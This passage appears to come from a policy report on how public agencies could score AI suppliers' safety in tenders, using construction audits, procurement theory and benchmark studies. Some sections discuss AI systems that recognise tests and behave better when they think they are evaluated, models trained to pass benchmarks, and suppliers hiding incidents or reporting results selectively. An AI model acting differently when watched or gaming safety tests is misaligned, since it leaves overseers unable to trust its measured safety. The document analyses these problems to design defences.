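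An AI index would need more checks than Acea required. Seven audits with 34 checks each make 238 checks. A supplier that really passes 90% of checks could, by chance, get an index anywhere from about 86 to 94. At €60,000 a mark, the difference between those two results is worth about €460,000 in the casework tender. The uncertainty is larger if failures tend to occur together. To be 95% confident that a rare but serious failure occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, auditors would need to check about 3,000 cases and find no such failure. Software can do some of the checks on thousands of logs, which is more practical than visiting thousands of building sites.

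One agency with one contract can't build a useful index. Andreyanov and colleagues say a scheme like Acea's suits only buyers that hold many auctions for similar work, and Acea awarded about 43 such contracts a year. It was also the largest buyer in its market, so its contractors had a strong reason to care about their scores. Government agencies would have to combine their audits and use a common list to have comparable influence on AI suppliers.

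*Should I Share or Should I not?* (Albano, Ferrarese and colleagues, 2025) studies whether agencies should share their blacklists of contractors that performed badly. Sharing makes the punishment much greater, because the contractor loses access to every agency at once. A shared index of audited performance would have a similar but milder effect. It would also spread mistakes, since a careless audit at one agency would lower the supplier's score in every tender. Suppliers should therefore be able to see their results and challenge them.

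Acea's long notice period is worth copying. More than two years passed between the first announcement and the first scored auction, partly because Acea needed time to collect data, and contractors made most of their improvements during that period. A government could begin auditing now, tell each supplier its results, and publish the date from which results will count towards tender scores.

AI suppliers probably wouldn't improve everything as quickly. Many of Acea's checks concerned fences, signs and documents, and an AI supplier could probably fix its logs and human review about as fast. But training a model to report honestly on its work may need research that nobody has done yet, so the Acea result is weak evidence of how developers would respond to that part of the index.

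### Scoring newcomers

A company that has never worked for the government has no audit record, but it still needs a safety score. Suppose two established suppliers in the casework tender have indexes of 90 and 70, and each safety mark is worth €60,000. Giving a newcomer 0 would put it €5.4m behind the better supplier and make winning almost impossible. Under Acea's rule it would get 80, which would put it €600,000 behind the better supplier and €600,000 ahead of the worse one.

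Starting newcomers at the average index is fairly neutral, but it rewards a supplier for shedding a bad record. The supplier with an index of 70 could gain €600,000 by bidding through a new company. The agency should therefore attach the record to the people and systems that will do the work, as well as to the company's name. It could also start newcomers a little below the average, though this would make it harder for real newcomers to win.

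Acea's average also depended on who else bid, so a newcomer couldn't know its own index beforehand. A fixed starting value, such as last year's average across all suppliers, would avoid this. It would also be better to replace the starting value gradually. Under Acea's rule, a contractor with six terrible audits still got the average, and the seventh could suddenly ruin its score. A smoother rule would be:

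index = (number of audits × average audit result + 7 × starting value) / (number of audits + 7)

The starting value matters less as audits accumulate. With a starting value of 80, a supplier that averages 60 in its audits would have an index of 70 after seven audits and 65 after 21.

Acea's experience is a weak test of any newcomer rule because only three new firms bid after the scheme's first announcement. Another 36 firms that had bid before the announcement never bid again, but their departures were spread over time and didn't coincide with it, so the scheme may not have driven them away.

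An AI buyer can run a newcomer's system on closed cases before the award and use the result as the starting value. An equivalent test would have been impractical for Acea, because a crew would have had to lay a trial cable for every auction. The AI buyer could also accept audits from private customers if an independent auditor had used the same checks.

### Scoring new model versions

A construction company that buys safer equipment will usually still have it a year later. An AI supplier can replace its model overnight, and the new version may behave differently under the same product name.

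If a supplier keeps its full index when it changes models, it can earn a good record with a safe model and then switch to a cheaper, less safe one. If every update resets the index, suppliers with good records have a reason to delay updates, including ones that fix safety problems, while a supplier with a bad record could erase it by releasing a minor update.

The agency could split the index in two. One part would cover what the supplier does, such as reviewing the agent's work and reporting incidents, and would carry over when the supplier changes the model. The other would cover how the model behaves and would apply only to that version. For a new version, the agency would set a starting value by testing it on a sample of past cases, then gradually replace that value with results from live audits, as it would for a newcomer.

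Suppose the two parts have equal weight and a supplier scores 90 for its own conduct and 85 for its model, giving it an index of 87.5. If it switches to a model that scores 75 in the first test, the index falls to 82.5, which costs the supplier €300,000 in the next casework tender unless live audits turn out better. A supplier considering a cheaper model would have to take that into account. GSA's clause requires notice when a change weakens a model's guardrails, and that notice could trigger a new test. The agency should test other major updates too, since neither side may know in advance what has changed.

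Many bidders rent their models, and the split would also help in these cases. Two bidders with the same model could share its audit record and compete on how well they monitor it. A new company that uses a model with a long record would count as a newcomer only on its own part of the index. The model's developer would also benefit from good audits at every agency that uses the model, whichever bidder supplied it. Bidders sometimes modify the models they rent, and if the changes are substantial, the shared record should only be a starting point.

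The split may also make the scheme easier to defend under EU law, because the offered model's record of behavior describes the product in the bid, while the company's past conduct describes the bidder. A court might not accept that distinction, especially if few suppliers have access to a model with a good record. The agency may have to make the company's record a condition of entry rather than score it. According to Todesco's *The Importance of Reputation in Public Contract Bids*, the 2014 EU directive made it possible to use past performance to limit who may bid, but Andreyanov and colleagues read EU law as allowing this only for extremely severe misconduct.

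## Detecting and limiting manipulation of the safety score

Suppliers compete for the safety mark rather than for safety itself, whether the mark comes from a test or an audit. A criterion is manipulable if a supplier can raise its mark without raising the quality the mark stands for. Nearly every safety criterion is manipulable to some degree, because the agency can't observe safety directly.

A safety mark can be too high because the supplier trained its system to pass the test or gave the agency false or selective information, or because an evaluator favoured the supplier. These problems need different remedies. An agency can keep the test questions secret to prevent systems from memorising them, and add a second evaluator in case the first is bribed, but neither measure replaces the other.

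### Training to the test

If the casework agency publishes 500 harmful requests that a system must refuse, a supplier can train its system to refuse those 500. The system will get full marks, but it may still comply when an applicant words a request differently. The supplier did what the scoring rule rewarded, so it hasn't necessarily been dishonest.

A badly chosen scoring formula makes the safety score even easier to manipulate. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on up to 22 AI models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an AI agent did and judges whether each is unsafe. The headline score combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

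About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct. It scores 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model at recognising safe records, scored only 0.702. If the score were the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, always answering "unsafe" would score 0.5, the same as guessing. An agency can find this kind of flaw with very little effort by running a few trivial strategies, such as refusing everything, through its formula before publishing it.

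There is good evidence that scores on capability benchmarks can differ from performance on real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that developers sometimes train AIs to the benchmark, much as schools teach to an exam. They gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people.

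*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models, none of which met Epoch's standard for employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. In a tender under the example rule, which weights capability at 30%, a gap of 17 marks would be worth about €1.5m, but a buyer that relied on the index would have treated the two models as equals.

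The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI trained its model to score well on the benchmarks. Epoch's tasks may need different skills. The October version also had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so a gap of 17 points amounts to less than two tasks.

AI audits also have a problem that construction audits don't, because a capable model can sometimes tell a test from real work and may behave better when it detects a test. Suppose that a system acts safely in 99% of the cases it classifies as tests and 90% of all others. If it recognises 80% of the agency's test cases, the agency will measure a safe rate of about 97%. On real work the rate will be 90%, so 100,000 cases will produce 10,000 failures instead of the roughly 2,800 the agency expected. The supplier may not know about this gap either.

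### How much weight a manipulable criterion should get

A simple model shows how much manipulation should reduce the weight on safety. Let q be the marks that a supplier gains through real improvements and g the marks it gains through gaming, which here means any work that raises the mark and nothing else:

safety mark = 50 + q + g

supplier's cost = aq²/2 + bg²/2

A large b means that the test is hard to game. If the scoring rule rewards each mark with r euros, the supplier adds marks of each kind until the next one costs r, so

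q = r/a and g = r/b

The agency values each real mark at v and a gamed mark at nothing. If the suppliers are alike, competition pushes the price down to cost, so the agency ends up paying for the gaming too. Its net gain is

vq − aq²/2 − bg²/2

Substituting r/a and r/b for q and g gives vr/a − r²/2a − r²/2b, which is highest when

r = v × b/(a + b)

The agency should offer half of what a real mark is worth to it if gaming the score costs suppliers as much as real safety work, and a fifth if gaming costs a quarter as much.

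For the casework tender, v is €60,000. Suppose that q real marks cost €3,000 × q², so a is €6,000:

| Cost of gaming, compared with real work | Best reward per mark | Real marks gained | Gamed marks | Agency's net gain | Net gain if it offers €60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming is impossible | €60,000 | 10 | 0 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Four times as much | €48,000 | 8 | 2 | €240,000 | €225,000 |
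| The same | €30,000 | 5 | 5 | €150,000 | €0 |
| A quarter as much | €12,000 | 2 | 8 | €60,000 | −€900,000 |

A little gaming does little harm. In the second row, the agency loses only €15,000 by ignoring it. In the last row, offering the full €60,000 is much worse than not scoring safety, because the supplier gets 100 marks for a system that deserves 60 and the agency pays €1.2m for the 40 undeserved marks.

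A lower reward reduces gaming and real work in the same proportion, so it doesn't make the marks more accurate. In the last row, four fifths of the improvement is fake at either reward. Making the test harder to game improves both the accuracy of the marks and the agency's gain. Moving from the last row to the one above it is worth €90,000 to the agency, which is roughly the most it should be willing to spend on a better test.

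The agency won't know a or b, but it can use test results to estimate the fraction b/(a + b), because this equals q/(q + g), the share of the improvement that is real. Suppose that suppliers' marks have risen by 20 on a published test but by only 10 on fresh questions of the same kind. About half of the improvement is real, so the agency should offer about half of its true valuation, including harm to applicants.

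Gaming can also change who wins. Suppose supplier P never games the test. Supplier Q pays twice as much as P for real safety work, but can game the test for a quarter of what real work costs P. If each mark is worth €60,000, P offers a system that deserves 60 marks and gets 60. Q offers one that deserves 55 but gets 95, and can win even if its other costs are up to €1.05m higher than P's. Halving the reward per mark cuts that advantage to about €260,000, because the advantage grows with the square of the reward.

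In the model, gaming is pure waste. But training a system to refuse 500 harmful requests probably makes it refuse some other harmful ones, so the best reward may be higher than the formula suggests. The training may also make the system refuse legitimate requests, in which case gaming does harm and the reward should be lower. The model also assumes that only the winner pays these costs, although suppliers usually train to a test before they bid, so the losers pay for that training too.

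### Under-reported injuries in construction

Construction clients have long used injury rates to decide which contractors may bid. The labour economist Peter Philips warns in Safety+Health's *Screening for safety* that this gives contractors a reason to under-report injuries, as do insurance premiums that rise with each claim. Michael Wright of the United Steelworkers union says in the same article that the rates are "much too easy to play games with".

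Under-reporting of injuries is common. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* reviewed 20 studies, in which between 20% and 91% of workers with a work-related injury or illness did not report it to management or a compensation programme. Some were afraid of the consequences, some found reporting too much trouble, and some thought injuries were just part of the job. Workers can have these reasons whether or not their employer bids for contracts, so the review can't show how much tenders add to the problem. But the reasons suggest that a contractor could keep its reported injury rate low without falsifying anything, by making injuries awkward to report.

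Small firms have the strongest incentive to hide injuries. The usual US injury rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked. Wilbanks (2019), in *Contractor Safety Prequalification*, points out that one injury gives a firm with ten workers a rate of 10. If a client excludes firms with a rate above 3, that injury prevents the firm from bidding, and hiding it brings the reported rate down to zero. Even a ten-worker firm whose true long-run rate is exactly 3 would have an injury about once every three years and, if it reported honestly, would fail the test that year through bad luck.

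An AI supplier would have the same temptation if the agency gave marks for reporting few incidents. Suppose each reported incident lowers the supplier's score in the next tender by one mark, so hiding it saves €60,000. If auditors find one hidden incident in ten, the penalty for hiding one has to exceed €600,000 to deter the supplier. If a reported incident instead lowers the score by a tenth of a mark, a penalty of just over €60,000 is enough. A buyer should therefore be lenient about incidents that suppliers report promptly and strict about those it discovers itself.

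### Choosing which results to report

A supplier can also mislead an agency with accurate results by choosing which tests to report. This is easy in AI safety because tests often rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank AI models. Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked models similarly. Among benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, safety detection or bias, the correlations were often close to zero or negative. The paper notes that many safety concepts have several dimensions, so it doesn't treat these low correlations as a sign that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

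Wang and colleagues found similar disagreement when they ran three of their benchmarks on the same 18 models. The table shows each model's score, from 0 to 1, and its rank:

| Model | Does not complete harmful tasks | Resists hidden instructions | Recognises harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 (1st) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.04 (18th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 (13th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.79 (6th) |
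| o3-mini | 0.77 (4th) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.97 (1st) |

If each supplier could choose its own test, all three could truthfully say that their model came first. Llama-3.1-8B may also lead on the first test partly because it is less capable, since that test counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

Selective reporting helps a supplier even when the tests measure the same thing. Suppose a system's marks vary between tests with a standard deviation of 5. A supplier that runs four tests and reports only the best result gains about 5 marks on average, worth around €300,000 in the casework tender.

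Developers already publish their own safety comparisons. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it said the model caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model tested. OpenAI had selected tasks meant to provoke bad behaviour and used the same generic set-up for each model, without the extra protections in its own products. These choices seem reasonable, and nothing suggests that OpenAI manipulated the result. But a bidder that chooses the tasks, rivals and settings can strongly influence the ranking. The agency would also be buying a product with the protections switched on, so it needs to test the product in that form.

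A safety benchmark may also measure mostly capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed that apparent progress on safety can be hard to separate from gains in general capability. If the casework agency used such a benchmark, a supplier could raise its safety mark just by offering a more capable model. Capability would then decide up to 50% of the total score instead of the published 30%.

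How closely a safety mark tracks capability can depend as much on the marking formula as on the test. In Wang and colleagues' data, R-Judge's headline mark correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model recognised, taken from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16. The agency can check how closely the marks track capability before the tender by comparing safety and capability marks across a broad range of models. It needs more models than there are bidders. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a strong trade-off between two of the safety measures (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

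### Evaluators who favour a bidder

Evaluators use judgement when they mark a monitoring plan or an incident response plan, so a supplier can try to influence them. Burguet and Che (2004), in *Competitive procurement with corruption*, model two suppliers that know each other's costs. Each submits an offer and secretly promises the evaluator a bribe if it wins. The evaluator can exaggerate one supplier's quality by a limited amount, and does so for the supplier that promises the larger bribe if the exaggeration is enough to make it win.

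The better supplier always wins when the evaluator is honest, because it only has to beat its rival's best offer by a tiny margin. If the evaluator is corrupt, the better supplier must either outbid its rival's bribe or make an offer good enough to win even when the evaluator exaggerates the rival's score. The weaker supplier can make both difficult by switching unpredictably between a large bribe with a high price and a small bribe with a low price, since an offer that beats one combination may lose to the other.

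Let D be the better supplier's advantage in euros and m the value of the marks that the evaluator can add. If m is at most a third of D, the better supplier still wins every time. Otherwise,

chance that the better supplier wins = 1/2 + D/(6m)

If D is €300,000 and a mark is worth €60,000, the chances are:

| Marks the evaluator can add | Value of those marks | Better supplier's chance of winning |
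|---|---|---|
| 1 | €60,000 | 100% |
| 5 | €300,000 | 67% |
| 10 | €600,000 | 58% |

By the paper's formulas, an evaluator who can add five marks costs the agency about €430,000 on average, although the average bribe is only €300,000. The suppliers add the bribe to their prices and also compete less on price. If the evaluator can add more than about six marks, even the better supplier earns more than it would under an honest evaluator, so the agency can't rely on that supplier to complain. If the evaluator can add only one mark, the agency gains, because the better supplier cuts its price so that the other supplier can't win by bribing the evaluator.

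Burguet and Che prove that when the evaluator is corrupt, the buyer should reward quality at less than its true value. A small cut in the reward loses very little useful quality and makes every inflated mark worth less. They also find that the buyer shouldn't handicap the better supplier to cancel out its advantage, and may even need to handicap the weaker one, because bribery does the most damage when the two are closely matched.

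Huang and Xia (2019), in *Procurement auctions under quality manipulation corruption*, find by contrast that the buyer may need to reward quality above its true valuation so that the more efficient supplier wins. In their main model, the evaluator favours the less efficient supplier before the tender begins. Raising the reward for quality makes inflated marks more valuable, but it increases the more efficient supplier's advantage even faster.

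The same reasoning applies to suppliers X and Y from the earlier example, in which X is better at safety and Y has a slightly lower basic cost. Suppose that the evaluator adds 7 marks to one of them and that both suppliers know which. The table shows the winner and the price minus €60,000 for each real mark above 50, which the agency wants to be low:

| Reward per mark | Evaluator favours Y | Evaluator favours X |
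|---|---|---|
| €60,000 | Y wins, €8.22m | X wins, €8.62m |
| €62,000 | X wins, €7.81m | X wins, €8.68m |

With an honest evaluator and a reward of €60,000, the figure would be €8.20m. If the evaluator favours Y, a small increase in the reward returns the contract to X. The agency then does better than with an honest evaluator because competition from Y forces X to bid close to its cost. If the evaluator favours X, a higher reward only makes X's inflated marks more expensive.

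Huang and Xia find that a minimum standard followed by a price contest can also do better than scoring when the favourite is the weaker supplier. This is an exception to Asker and Cantillon's result that scoring is never worse on average. A minimum prevents the favourite from choosing the quality level that suits it best.

More competition may not help either. Another bidder usually narrows the best supplier's lead over the next best, while inflated marks are worth as much as before, so a favoured supplier can find it easier to win.

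The two papers therefore don't support a general rule about raising or lowering the weight. Huang and Xia warn that to use their results, a buyer needs to know the suppliers' costs and the extent of the manipulation. An agency with that information would do better to replace the corrupt evaluator than to adjust the weight.

A more practical approach is to limit how many marks one person can add. If three evaluators mark each offer independently and the agency averages their marks, a corrupt evaluator who could have added 5 marks alone can add only 1.7. In the example with an advantage of €300,000, this is just low enough for the better supplier to win every time. Using the middle mark instead of the average reduces the influence of one extreme mark even more. The agency has to pay two more evaluators, but it can then spot a problem by checking whether one of them regularly gives the same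 supplier higher marks than the others do. Using three evaluators won't work if a supplier has influenced all of them, or if a senior official has told them which supplier to prefer. The agency can also draw evaluators at random shortly before the marking, as Acea did with its auditors.

Suppliers can also bribe the inspector who checks their work after the award. In *Procurement design with corruption*, Burguet (2017) finds that when such bribery is possible, the best contract asks for less quality from both the most and the least efficient contractors. In Che's model, the buyer never reduces quality from the most efficient one. Burguet's result may be a reason for the casework agency to pay less for the last few safety marks when an inspector's judgement decides them.

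### What the defences cost and how they fail

The agency has five main ways to limit manipulation by suppliers:

| Defence | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the agency runs itself | Staff time, especially for marking | The system in use does worse on the same test than the one the supplier submitted |
| Unpublished test questions | New questions for every tender | One supplier does much worse on new questions than on old ones, while its rivals don't |
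| Random audits of live work | Auditors and access to logs | Applicants' complaints reveal errors at a higher rate than the audits do |
| Several tests of the same property | More testing for the agency and bidders | One supplier's marks differ widely between tests that usually agree |
| A lower weight on safety | Less real safety | Usually no visible sign |

**Tests that the agency runs itself** prevent suppliers from choosing their own results. The main expense is marking, because a realistic task seldom has a single correct answer. Hong and colleagues say that evaluating AI on their tasks takes more work than on most standard benchmarks. If two people each spend 15 minutes marking every case, 400 cases from each of five bidders take 1,000 hours. At €60 an hour, that costs €60,000, or 0.4% of the casework contract. In the earlier model, a test that made gaming cost as much as real work,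 instead of a quarter as much, would be worth €90,000, which is €30,000 more than the marking costs.

Using a published benchmark is cheaper but riskier. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety depends on how a system interacts with its users and its setting, which is another reason for the agency to use its own closed cases.

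The agency also has to make sure the product it tested is the one the supplier delivers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which audits how academic papers misstate what AI models can do, calls for papers to report the exact model version and how the researchers elicited its behaviour. The agency could record the same details with each safety score and rerun part of the test after delivery.

Keeping the test questions unpublished stops suppliers from training on them, but it also makes it harder for suppliers to know what the agency wants. The agency can help by publishing the types of failure it will test, the marking method and some sample questions. A supplier that wants a high mark then has to prepare for the full range of those failures.

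A supplier that runs its system on its own servers can read every secret test question as soon as the agency asks it, so the agency should assume that each question is useful for only one tender. It can still reuse some old questions to look for gaming, by comparing each supplier's pass rates on old and new questions. If a supplier passes 98% of 400 old questions and 93% of 400 new ones, the new ones are almost certainly harder for it. If every supplier shows the same drop, the new questions are probably just more difficult, but if only one does, it may have trained on the old ones.

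Random audits are the best defence against systems that recognise tests, because the audited cases are real. They can also catch false reports, but their results arrive too late to affect the current award. An agency can get some of the same benefit before the award by hiding test cases among ordinary closed cases and making them look alike. If a system behaves much better on obvious tests than on hidden ones, it probably recognises the obvious ones.

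Using several tests of the same property makes gaming more expensive. Suppose the safety mark is the average of four tests, a supplier has to game each one separately, and real improvements raise all four. Gaming the average then costs four times as much as gaming a single test. If gaming one test costs a quarter as much as real work, gaming all four costs the same as real work, and the best reward rises from a fifth of the true value to half.

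This works only if the tests measure the same kind of safety in different ways. Separate tests for refusal, hidden instructions and honest reporting cover more kinds of safety, but a supplier can still game each one for its marks. A better example is a pair of tests in Wang and colleagues' study. One checks whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and the other checks whether models answer disguised harmful requests. Their scores had a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, although the estimate is imprecise and both tests relied on AI graders from the same company. Using more than one version of a test can also reveal differences that a single version misses. For example, 11 of the 22 models refused every request with one kind of disguise, but no model got a perfect score with three kinds.

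**A lower weight** costs almost nothing to administer, and it is the right choice when the agency can't improve its test. But the agency can't tell from the marks whether it has lowered the weight enough, because the share of improvement that is fake stays the same. Lowering the weight also gives up some real safety. For the casework system, the agency could put a low weight on written plans and keep a high weight on errors in closed cases, where results are fairly hard to fake if the agency chooses and marks the cases itself. It should set the weight on refusals according to how much of suppliers' improvement remains when they are tested on new questions.

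## Safety that is left out of the score or slips after the award

Even a test that no supplier can game covers only part of what the casework agency cares about. An unscored criterion is something the buyer values but gives no points for. For example, the agency might give points for refusing harmful requests but none for how the agent handles a case unlike any in the test. Safety that earned points can also get worse after the award, when the winner no longer has a rival to beat.

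### Why rewarding one task can draw effort from another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

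An AI supplier may respond to a safety score in the same way. Suppose it has ten safety staff and splits them between scored work, such as refusals, and unscored work, such as looking for failures that the tests miss. Each kind has diminishing returns, so n people produce √n units of improvement. Unscored work still earns the supplier something, because other customers may notice it. If x people do scored work, then

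supplier's gain = a × √x + b × √(10 − x)

where a is the reward for scored work and b the reward for unscored work. The supplier moves people across until one more person would add the same amount on either side. That happens when

x / (10 − x) = (a/b)²

| Reward for scored work, compared with unscored | Staff on scored work | Staff on unscored work | Scored improvement | Unscored improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
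| The same | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Double | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Triple | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Doubling the reward raises scored safety by 26% and cuts unscored safety by 37%. If the agency values both kinds equally, the total falls from 4.47 to 4.24, so it pays more for a slightly worse system. The loss is larger if each kind of safety is worth little without the other, because overall safety is then closer to the product of the two safety levels, which falls from 5 to 4.

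Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why contracts for remodelling a home rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A homeowner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would draw the builder away from both. Commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can check quality and reward speed as well. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus. They also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and would cancel out any deadline.

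The proof assumes that people will do some unmeasured work without a bonus, because they don't mind a certain amount of work. A company might do so to protect its reputation, or because its staff care about safety. If the casework supplier would do no unscored work anyway, the agency loses nothing by rewarding the scored work.

The example also assumes that the supplier can't hire. If it could recruit as many people as it wanted at the same wage, it would respond to a doubled reward by adding 15 people to the scored work and leaving five on the unscored work. Rewarding one task draws effort away from another only when the two compete for something scarce. Experienced AI safety researchers are probably scarce, while people who can review draft decisions are much easier to find.

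Rewarding one task can also help with another. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the reward for a measured task should be higher if doing that task makes an unmeasured one easier. Keeping complete logs is a good candidate for such a reward, because logs speed up incident response, which the agency can score, and also help the supplier find failures that no test covers. A similar effect may partly explain why blackouts fell in Rome when Acea's auditors were mostly checking site safety.

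A buyer can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and the other tasks in a second job, with weaker rewards. The agency could score the casework supplier on its test results and pay another company a fixed fee to look for other failures. The casework supplier then couldn't move the people looking for those failures onto scored work. The second company would need access to the system, so the agency would have to require that in the main contract.

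### The US Air Force's tanker competition

The US Air Force held two tenders under very different rules for tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight. It wanted 179 of them, at a cost of roughly $35 billion. *Air Force KC-X Tanker Aircraft Program* (Gertler, 2011) recounts the history for the US Congress. Boeing offered a tanker based on its 767 airliner, and a team of Northrop Grumman and EADS, the parent company of Airbus, offered a larger one based on the Airbus A330.

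The first tender, in 2007 and 2008, listed 808 requirements, of which only about 37 were mandatory. The Air Force wanted an aircraft that could also carry cargo and passengers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Northrop “Clearly Provided” Best Value*, and it chose the larger aircraft. Boeing protested to the Government Accountability Office, which agreed that the Air Force had handled the tender badly, and the Pentagon then cancelled the competition.

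In the second tender, the Air Force used three steps:

- An aircraft had to meet 372 mandatory requirements, each marked as pass or fail.
- The Air Force adjusted each price for the aircraft's effectiveness in wartime, its fuel use, and the cost of building facilities for it.
- It would consider 93 extra features only if the prices were less than 1% apart, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tanker Answer* explains.

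An average tanker was expected to cost about $195m, so 1% was about $2m. If two bids were otherwise equal, a bidder that raised its price by more than $2m per aircraft to include extra features would get no credit for them.

This was a problem for the larger aircraft, because any ability to carry more than the mandatory load could help it only through the wartime adjustment or the tiebreaker. Its size probably hurt it in the other two adjustments, since larger aircraft tend to burn more fuel and need more space on the ground. Northrop's chief executive complained that the draft rules showed a "clear preference" for a smaller tanker. The final version changed few requirements, and Northrop withdrew 12 days after the Air Force published it. EADS later entered on its own. Both its aircraft and Boeing's met all 372 requirements, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force announces next tanker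 aircraft*, and Boeing won in February 2011.

We can't conclude that the new rule changed the winner, because the bidders and their prices had also changed and the first result came from a flawed evaluation. But the rule clearly affected who wanted to compete, since Northrop said in advance that it would leave the competition unless the Pentagon revised the rule.

The Air Force also had a reasonable case for the rule. Bidders in the first tender had been unsure what it valued most. The Secretary of the Air Force said the 93 features were useful, but that the people who would fly the aircraft did not want to pay much more for them. Leaving something out of the score is sensible if the buyer doesn't want to pay for it.

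The casework agency does want to pay for extra safety, so a similar rule would serve it badly. Suppose it required 70 safety marks and counted marks above that only when bids were within 1% of each other on price. A supplier bidding €9m could then spend at most about €90,000 on extra safety and stay within that margin. If ten more marks cost €200,000, the supplier wouldn't offer them, even though the agency values them at €600,000.

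### When no contract can specify the quality

The Air Force could have scored its 93 features, but buyers can't score some kinds of quality because they can't observe them before the award or prove afterwards that they were missing. In that case, price competition can select the worst supplier.

Suppose that two suppliers want the casework contract and that each is equally likely to be careful or careless. Only the supplier knows which it is. A careful supplier's system costs €9m and is worth €12m to the agency, while a careless one's costs €8m and is worth €10m. The lowest bid wins, and competition pushes the price down to the other supplier's cost:

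| Suppliers | Chance | Winner | Price | Agency's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careless | 25% | Careless | €8m | €2m |
| One of each | 50% | Careless | €9m | €1m |
| Both careful | 25% | Careful | €9m | €3m |

The agency gains €1.75m on average. If it picked a supplier at random and offered it €9m, the supplier would accept whether or not it was careful, and the agency would gain €2m on average. With five bidders, a careful supplier would win only if all five were careful, which happens about 3% of the time.

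Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, worked out when this kind of problem makes an auction the wrong choice. They found that the best procedure is often to make each supplier a take-it-or-leave-it offer in turn. The buyer gives up price competition to avoid selecting for low quality.

That solution is drastic, and a milder one often works better. In *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023) propose a minimum price, or floor. No supplier may bid below it, and if several bid the floor, the buyer chooses among them by lottery. Cheap suppliers can still win, but they can't improve their chances by being even cheaper. Above the floor, suppliers compete on price as usual, and the winner is paid the second-lowest bid.

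A worked example in Lopomo and colleagues' working paper has two suppliers with costs spread evenly over a range. If that range runs from zero to €10m, a supplier that costs €2m delivers something worth €7.2m, and one that costs €8m delivers something worth €19.2m. Value therefore rises with cost, but more slowly as cost goes up. The buyer's average gain depends on the floor:

| Floor | Buyer's average gain |
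|---|---|
| None (ordinary auction) | €3.33m |
| €7.5m | €3.68m |
| €10m (pure lottery) | €3.33m |

The middle option is best because the lottery replaces competition only among the cheaper suppliers, where an extra euro of cost makes the most difference to quality. A buyer that also counted suppliers' profits would choose the pure lottery in this example, since it would have no reason to save money by lowering the floor.

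Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, extends the idea to cases where low quality is a concern only in certain price ranges. The best auction then bars bids in those ranges, so a supplier that would have bid there has to move up to the next permitted price. Zhang gives the example of custom software, whose true stability the buyer may learn only long after signing the contract.

These results depend on cheaper suppliers also being worse. That is plausible for the service around an AI system, because a supplier can cut costs by hiring fewer reviewers. It is less plausible for the AI model itself, since a low price may just mean that the developer runs it more efficiently. The main model also assumes that each supplier's quality is fixed, so paying more can get the buyer a careful supplier but can't make a careless one more careful. A public agency would also struggle to defend awarding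 a €15m contract by lottery. The casework agency should probably score what it can test, and ask any supplier with a very low price to show how it will pay for the safety work that the agency can't test.

### More competition and worse performance

Contracts at the US Department of Defense provide evidence that stronger price competition can bring in worse suppliers. The department's buyers must advertise a contract on a central website if they expect it to be worth more than $25,000. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) compared contracts on either side of that threshold, all worth between $10,000 and $40,000 and awarded on price alone.

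Advertised contracts attracted about 60% more bids, and their prices were 6% lower. But they were 7% more likely to run over cost and 8% more likely to be delayed. The overruns and delays occurred mainly in services and in purchases that the researchers had classed as complex beforehand. Winners were also 60% farther from the buyer and less likely to be small businesses.

Most of the deterioration came from different firms winning, rather than from the same firms doing worse work under pressure. The firms that bid only when the buyer advertised a contract had slightly lower production costs than those it would have invited anyway, but were considerably more likely to overrun.

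Coviello and Mariniello's study in Italy found that publicity lowered prices without causing more delays. Carril and colleagues point out that the auctions may explain the difference. The Italian buyers mostly chose a bid close to the average rather than the lowest, and publicity added only about three bidders to an average of 36.

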